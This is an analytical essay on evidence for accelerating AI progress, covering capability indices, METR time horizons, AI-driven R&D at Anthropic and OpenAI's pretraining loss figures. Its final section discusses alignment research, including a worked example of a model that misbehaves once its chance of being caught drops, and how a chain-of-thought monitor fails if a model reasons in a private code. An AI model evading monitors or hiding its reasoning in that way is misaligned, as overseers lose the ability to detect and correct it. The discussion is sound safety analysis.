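The last step adds only 7 points on the easy test but 23 on the hard one, and on the index it is the same size as the earlier steps. Models tested on both link the two scales, so the index can rank a model that was tested on only one.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90 per cent. The data begin in December 2021, and the estimate of the slower rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain. Recent scores are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the faster rate.

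Reasoning models could still be the cause of the acceleration, even though the April 2024 breakpoint is five months before OpenAI announced o1. The fitted lines have to meet at the breakpoint, so they can't represent a sudden jump in scores, and such a jump would shift the estimated date. For example, if the best score had jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then risen by 15 points a year, the new line extended backwards would cross the old one in April. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method fits a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more gradual.

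The rate has been roughly constant since the break, as the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. That spring, Todd (2026) had looked for a further speed-up in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. For the industry as a whole, the index therefore shows one increase in the rate, with little sign so far of further increases.

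The index has no natural unit, so ten points at the top may not represent as much extra ability as ten points lower down. A different formula linking scores to capability could make the bend larger or smaller.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure has a more concrete unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts can spend eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

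chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, k is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon at 50 per cent success.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original tasks, the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon was about the same as for older models. The gap between the two horizons means that the model's success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, so a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 55 per cent of five-hour tasks instead of 50, its 50 per cent horizon would have been about 40 per cent longer. The upper end of the confidence interval for that horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data.

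In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a revised set of tasks. Over the full series since 2019, horizons had doubled about every 196 days, and since 2024 they had doubled every 89 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later with a horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two rates give different predictions for Opus 4.5:

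| Doubling time | Calculation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 60 × 2^(273/196) | 158 minutes |
| 89 days | 60 × 2^(273/89) | 503 minutes |

The measured 320 minutes is twice the slower rate's prediction but well below the faster rate's. These two models alone imply a doubling time of 113 days.

METR calculated both rates after Opus 4.5 came out, so neither is a true forecast. METR's first estimate, from March 2025, is a better test. METR put the doubling time at about seven months but said that progress since 2024 might have been faster, with a doubling every three to five months. Over nine months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes would have grown to about 146 minutes at the seven-month rate, and to between 209 and 480 minutes at the faster rates. Opus 4.5's result fell within the faster range, though that range is wide.

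Changing the tasks altered the trend for the same models. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks and 89 on the new ones. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5's by 11. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the second GPT-4 version therefore grew 3.6-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Reducing Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 per cent leaves 256 minutes, still far above 158.

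Newer models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The time horizon is therefore good evidence of faster progress up to early 2026, but it can't show whether progress has sped up since.

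Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took over its tasks but objects to its scale, which measures difficulty by human working time and sets the standard at a 50 per cent success rate. One payment-processing program took human experts nearly 24 hours, but a task can take that long because it is difficult or because there is a lot to write. This is a strong objection to claims that a model with a 24-hour horizon can do any day-long job, but a weaker one to the acceleration, because METR applied the same scale to every model and found very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent. The scale would create a false acceleration only if long tasks were easier for models than their length suggests, which is possible because the longest tasks have mattered only for recent models.

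The two series confirm each other less strongly than they seem to, because both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, the kind best suited to reinforcement learning.

### How software can enlarge a jump

The harness around a model can also add to an apparent leap in capability. In ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles on which o3 did so well, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored less than 1 per cent. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during long tasks.

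ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. Plotting 99.9 per cent after earlier results from the standard harness would attribute 37 points to the model that came from better software. The rise from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months is still very large, and the choice of harness explains only the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

### Reasoning models, compute or help from AI

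Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. More pretraining compute is a less likely cause, because few leading models of the period used far more training compute than GPT-4. AI assistance is also unlikely to explain a change in 2024, since coding agents were still weak. The fall in the loss of OpenAI's base models came in 2026, too late to explain the acceleration.

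Results from individual companies support the reasoning explanation. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 bend in the ECI was a bend in the results of OpenAI, which set the pace for the industry at the time. Anthropic's models showed no change in 2024. Their progress became about twice as fast in late 2025, when Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Each company sped up only once, by a factor of about two, so the frontier did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration also came from large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI's.

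This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic had offered a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since February 2025, so for the explanation to hold, the scale or quality of the company's reasoning training would have had to change in the autumn.

An industry's total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. The best score on a capability index can similarly start to rise faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

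### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders can seldom separate these causes, but Anthropic gave METR access to much of the relevant data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts that METR saw internal test scores, records of training compute and efficiency, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

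METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released.

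Few people had predicted an acceleration this large. METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The shape of the graph is open to dispute. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which could have produced a one-off jump. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports Ord's estimate that, allowing for this, progress since then has been only about 1.4 times as fast. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. METR had tried different statistical methods, sets of benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly all gave a figure of about two. A rate of 1.4 is still within METR's range, and all of these analyses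 still show some acceleration.

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, removing 80 per cent of the increase would leave it at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Part of its argument, as Rodriguez summarises it, is that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits METR's explanation, because the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

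The published evidence for the 80 per cent is thin. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because people made the estimates quickly and individual gains do not necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

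Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a road map" to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores. His point answers Ord's objection only for readers who trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

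Future results may help separate the explanations. A late switch to large-scale reasoning training should raise the growth rate once. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, the rate should keep rising unless something else, such as a shortage of compute, holds it back. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. It also found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that finding.

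### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a formal test for acceleration caused by AI, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as compute.

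In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

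On 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about a forecast. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say how much acceleration it expects, when, or from which models.

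Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had passed the threshold. This is less clear than the figure of 1.9 suggests, because the figure depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would give a smaller multiple.

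Meeting the threshold would establish that progress has a new rate and a new cause, but it would not imply a new kind of model. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work is only starting to contribute.

### Progress outside the benchmarks

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, which tested how well AI agents improve AI training without human help. METR gave agents up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already heavily optimised entry in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. These results are evidence against the idea that released models could already run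 AI research alone, but much weaker evidence about how much they speed up the people using them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. AI completes far shorter tasks there than METR's trend would suggest. The length of the research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. METR accepts part of this criticism. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

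Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR notes that scores on maths tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Naam's comparison covers only a few months and uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. It can't show whether progress on real work sped up in 2024, or whether Anthropic's did in 2025, but it gives good reason to doubt that useful work has advanced as fast as test scores.

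## OpenAI's pretraining loss figures of November 2026

Most benchmarks test finished models, so their scores combine the effects of pretraining, later training and software. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures for pretraining alone, giving the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards on a single test. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that presents the figures, Jakub Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from lower loss. If he is right, abilities can appear suddenly because of an old and simple trend, without any change in how companies build their models.

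### What OpenAI measured

The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company kept out of the training data. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot, so the test was the same for every model. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on its results most to judge progress in pretraining. He notes that loss on code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and the series starts with GPT-3.5.

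The table lists the values that OpenAI and Microsoft have stated in words, including a range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
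| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in the forecast | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

OpenAI's loss figures are approximate. They are less than half the losses in the Chinchilla experiments, probably because code is much more repetitive than prose, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

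### Three flat years and a steep fall

The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) describes the rest of the series. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, whose loss was lower and close to that of the later GPT-5.5. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2 Astra. A further gap separates that model from one OpenAI has so far used only internally.

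OpenAI attributes the steep fall in pretraining loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research. It also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Microsoft then tested one of its own base models on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and said this was similar to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so he called the numbers directly comparable.

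The 2026 models support Raschka's view that pretraining had merely become boring. But in December 2025 the series was almost flat apart from GPT-4.5, and someone could reasonably have called it a plateau, as some people did after the 2024 reports of a slowdown.

The flat stretch has a less dramatic explanation, though. OpenAI seems to have trained few base models with much more compute than GPT-4, and a company can use better methods to make a model cheaper instead of lowering its loss. If a new model reaches the old loss with a fifth of the compute, the chart shows no progress even though the method has improved a lot.

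### How large the fall is

The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, which multiplies the typical probability of each correct token by e^0.15, or 1.16. On a passage of 100 tokens, the improvements multiply:

e^(0.15 × 100) = e^15 ≈ 3.3 million

The newer model therefore makes a typical 100-token passage of this code about 3.3 million times more probable than GPT-4 did. Because both losses are rounded, the true factor could be between about 1.2 million and 8.9 million. The factor is large mostly because the passage is long; for a 10-token line, it is only 4.5. Even the newer model gives the 100-token passage a probability of only about 10⁻³³.

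The share of the reducible loss that the change removed would be a better measure of it. That share depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. The table shows results for three possible floors, and its forecast uses 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
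| 0.3 | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 48% | 44% |

If the loss floor is 0.6, models since GPT-4 have removed about half of the reducible loss, and the next step would remove nearly half of what remains. If the floor is 0.3, they have removed about a quarter.

The floor also affects how much extra compute the improvement is equivalent to. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 34 per cent. If code followed the same slope, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be equivalent to using about 5 times the compute with a floor of 0.3, and about 40 times with a floor of 0.6. A fivefold gain would be modest for more than three years' work, while a fortyfold gain would be large, especially if most of it came in a single year.

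Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow as it approaches the floor, while smaller reductions bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is plausible, since the predictions still to be improved may be those that require the most understanding. If he is right, the same fall in loss can bring different gains in intelligence, and nobody can say how the gain changes without knowing where the floor is.

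### Whether abilities arrive at particular losses

Pachocki associates each stage of the series with an ability. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively, and models below 0.8 had what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

Mathematics is his best example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. After the upgrade, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. The company was already watching for this ability, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from people paying more attention. All-or-nothing marking could still have exaggerated it, because a proof with one bad step counts as a failure.

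The jump may also have been less abrupt than this account suggests. AI Beat's *Product-Market Fit, Demonstrated in Invoices* describes an internal OpenAI reasoning model that, around the middle of 2026, disproved a 1946 conjecture in discrete geometry about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If this model was earlier than the one at 0.76, at least one major result came before the supposed threshold, but if they were the same model, the result is part of the jump.

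A more serious weakness is that OpenAI identified the thresholds only after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki himself stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at these losses, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Any measure that falls over time, such as the price of computer memory, has some value on the day an ability appears, and one could call that value a threshold. thezvi similarly asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability exists only because everything has been improving at once.

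The upgrade may also have changed more than the base model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September flagship, attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". If the upgrade combined a better base model with better reasoning training, it can't show which made the difference.

The years before 2026 are the strongest evidence against a simple link between pretraining loss and capabilities. Epoch AI found that after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and o3 scored 147.1 seven months later. The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed in this period, apart from GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet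 GPT-5 had already outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks before GPT-5.5 existed.

Pachocki replies that pretraining gives a model latent abilities, which prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then draws out. For example, GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought, which encouraged OpenAI to develop its later reasoning models. If so, abilities could keep improving for years at the same loss, as developers got better at drawing them out.

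That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. An ability that appears as the loss falls counts as a new latent ability, and one that appears while the loss stays flat counts as an old latent ability that someone has drawn out. A test would need to vary the loss while keeping later training the same. OpenAI could give GPT-4's base model the same later training as its 2026 models and see whether it solves any open problems. If it fails after every reasonable attempt, the lower loss, or something that came with it, was necessary. If it succeeds, the supposed threshold at 0.76 was mostly a threshold in reasoning training.

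Smaller experiments suggest that pretraining loss does matter. In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, it predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The perplexity-capability correspondence also gives some reason to expect models with equal loss to have equal abilities, but only if they share the same pretraining data. OpenAI's data surely changed between 2022 and 2026. MAI-2 can partly test whether loss on this code sets the level of latent ability. If it does, MAI-2 should do about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after equivalent further training, even though another company built it.

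So the evidence supports a weaker claim than Pachocki's. Better pretraining probably helped make the mathematical results possible, but one upgrade can't establish that 0.76 was the threshold.

### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. He says he does not know what these capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

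Unlike the earlier thresholds, this range is on record before the result, so it is a genuine prediction. But it is very loose, with no specific ability and no minimum improvement that would count as transformative, so almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. The fall from 0.76 would be 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Expecting a fall of that size to matter as much again assumes that equal reductions in loss bring roughly equal or increasing gains, which is uncertain because the floor is unknown.

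Pachocki also thinks that what happened in mathematics could happen in pretraining research, with many fundamental advances as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, now at OpenAI, summarises the mechanism in a remark that thezvi quotes: clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at producing clever ideas. Pachocki's main reason for doubt is that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. An idea for pretraining has to be tested in training runs, while a proof only has to be correct, and the runs that show whether an idea works at full scale are expensive. His reason for optimism about speed is that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. Both reasons are reasonable, and the loss figures can't show which matters more, because OpenAI says automation has contributed only a little so far.

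### Tokenizers, code and a small test set

Some of the pattern could come from how the loss was measured. thezvi raises the concern that the figures may not correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which increased the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse.

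If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for this code, a later model's reported loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The flat stretch would then hide an improvement of 0.05, a third of the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The fall in 2026 would remain if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout.

O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the wider objection that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ. Suleyman proposes reporting bits per byte instead, which corrects for this:

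bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

For example, a loss of 0.819 with tokens that average 4 bytes comes to 0.295 bits per byte. A model that predicts equally well with tokens that average 3.5 bytes would have a loss of 0.717 but the same number of bits per byte. Reporting bits per byte largely answers the objection about tokenizers, and companies could easily do it.

The loss figures do not correct for differences in training data. More code in the training mix can lower the loss on code without improving the model at anything else, as with the RedPajama models that Lourie and colleagues examined. The fall in OpenAI's loss began with GPT-5.3, a generation that included a specialised coding model, and coding agents were a commercial priority throughout the period. More recent training text could also lower the loss, because it covers the libraries and practices that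 current programmers use. Loss figures for ordinary prose would show how much of the fall is specific to code. If loss on prose fell just as steeply, the data mix would be a much weaker explanation.

According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which thezvi doubts but accepts is possible. OpenAI has acknowledged that the held-out data set is small. A small test set does more harm when researchers use it to choose between methods than it does through random error, since every model predicts the same code and an unusually hard passage raises all the scores together. If 100 versions of a training recipe are equally good, and chance moves each score by about 0.005, the top scorer will look about 0.013 better than it is. That is small next to 0.15, though years of choosing by the same test could add to it. Pachocki says that many teams have put a lot of effort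 into optimising perplexity.

Microsoft's MAI-2 reached about the same loss as one of OpenAI's 2026 models, which is some evidence that the lower values are not entirely an artefact of OpenAI tuning its methods to its own code. However, Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. A similar result from Google or Anthropic would be more convincing.

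Even a perfectly measured loss leaves out a good deal about a model. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. A model that predicts human code very well will also predict its typical bugs. O'Shei adds that perplexity can't be used to determine what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. He is right that loss doesn't measure behaviour, but his objection matters mainly for the limits on development that Pachocki wants to base on perplexity, and much less for whether models have become more capable.

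### Better data or better models

If the 2026 fall is real, it matters whether it came from new kinds of model or from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate these two causes for 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

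They could not compare the results by loss on a fixed test set, because the training texts differed and the comparison would have favoured whichever text was most like the test. They instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which is noisier. OpenAI's chart has the same problem, because it compares base models by loss on one fixed set of code although their training data changed over the years.

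At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The improvements were largely independent. Adding a fixed amount for each model recipe and each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so the newer models showed their benefits even on older data.

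This makes data a natural first explanation to consider when a company's loss falls. Cleaner or better-chosen text is also the least dramatic of the possible causes, since it would leave the architecture and training objective unchanged. The finding may not carry over to frontier models, though, because the largest runs in the experiment used less than a millionth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Patel and Han think that small models gain more from careful selection because they have so little capacity, whereas a large model can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times.

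Their comparison also understates what model research achieved. Many design changes made large runs possible without making small ones more efficient, for example by keeping training stable or fitting more computation into the same memory. Such benefits hardly show up in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The data end in 2025, before OpenAI's steep fall, and include no synthetic text, which frontier companies now use widely. Patel and Han consider it an open question whether synthetic text can replace new human writing without making models worse. If it can't, the main source of past efficiency gains may run low.

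### The missing axis

The chart can't show whether a scaling law broke, because it plots loss against date rather than compute. OpenAI attributes the results to investments in research and compute, an explanation that covers both larger training runs and more efficient ones.

If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the 2020 exponent predicts a loss of about 0.81, and the refitted Chinchilla slope with a floor of 0.6 predicts nearly the same. With a floor of 0.3, that slope predicts about 0.70. GPT-4.5 cannot have reached 0.70, since Pachocki still treats that as a level for future models. So either the floor is higher than 0.3, the slope for code is shallower, OpenAI used less than ten times the compute, or the run fell short of its forecast. Only a shortfall against the forecast would be a break in the scaling law, and OpenAI's Mark Chen has said that there was none.

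The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 models. Under the 2020 exponent, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute. If OpenAI's newest base models used about 37 times as much compute as GPT-4, the old scaling law would explain the steep fall on the chart, which would follow a few years in which the company had trained few larger models. If they used only five times as much, something else improved a great deal, perhaps the data, the architecture or the share of code in the mix. OpenAI could settle whether compute explains the fall by publishing its compute figures.

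## What this means for alignment research on current models

Alignment researchers disagree about how far findings from current models will carry over to later ones, and the main positions date from 2022 or earlier.

### Failures that appear first in a weaker form

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI, argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expects someone to build a slightly worse AI system before anyone builds an extremely capable one, because many developers are competing and even a small improvement is worth money. He counts a transition as gradual if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be much faster growth than today's.

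Christiano's claim supports research on current models only if failures also appear first in a weaker form. A model that could deceive its developers skilfully would then have predecessors that did so clumsily. Researchers could catch the clumsy attempts and test remedies while little was at stake.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues for empirical work that depends less on continuity between current and future models. It accepts that some serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic concludes that researchers need access to the most capable models available, so that their findings have to carry over only from one generation to the next.

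The weak point in both arguments is that abilities can improve smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose a model has a goal its developers don't want, and misbehaves whenever its expected gain from doing so is positive. It gains one point if it isn't caught and loses one if it is. If p is the probability of getting caught, the expected gain is 1 − 2p.

| Version | Probability of getting caught | Expected gain | Behaviour |
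|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.3 | Good |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.1 | Good |
| 3 | 0.45 | +0.1 | Misbehaves at every opportunity |

The model's skill at avoiding detection improves in equal steps, but its behaviour changes all at once. Partial credit wouldn't remove this jump, because the behaviour changed, not just its score. Researchers could have predicted the change from the first two versions by measuring p, but not by counting only misbehaviour.

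### Abilities that undo earlier methods

In his 2022 series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt argued that having more of something can produce a different kind of behaviour. He gave the example of uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but can sustain a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed densely together. He expected future models to fail in ways that current ones give little sign of, and wanted researchers to use thought experiments as well as measurements. But he also wrote that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, so he was not arguing against experiments on current models.

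Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, took a more pessimistic view in 2022. He argued that skills such as reasoning and planning work in many fields, so a system that gets good enough at them will become capable in fields it never trained on. He thought nothing similar would keep its goals in line with what its developers wanted. Its abilities would therefore generalise further than its good behaviour, and alignment methods that had seemed to work would fail at about the same time. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people have used the intelligence it gave them to invent contraception.

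Both arguments overlook that a new ability threatens a method only if the method relied on models not having it. Suppose a monitor reads a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. The monitor would work as well as before if the model suddenly learned to add three-digit numbers, but it would be useless if the model learned to reason in a private code. The model wouldn't have to be a new kind of system in either case. For example, the models that began to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of about 2.2 did so with no change in their data or training method.

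Soares's argument is also hard to test, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist. Some evidence from current models counts against it. OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreak attempts much better than GPT-4o did, so reasoning and behaviour can improve together. Soares could reply that o1 is still well short of the level of capability he has in mind.

The two sides have even disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forum thread about a debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, one commenter estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level a year or two later. Another objected that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", an older benchmark for language models. Both could be right, since GPT-3 could have been only slightly ahead of the trend in loss and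 still have surprised people with what it could do.

### Predictable loss with unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic took a third position, arguing that a model's loss on a broad range of text is highly predictable but its specific abilities and outputs are not. They compared the loss to seasonal averages and the abilities and outputs to daily weather. Any one task accounts for a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

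Their examples vary in strength. Improvement on three-digit addition looks much more gradual when measured by the loss on the answer. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent on MMLU and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 per cent, but those sizes are too far apart to show whether the improvement was sudden. Google models that write programs are a better example. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

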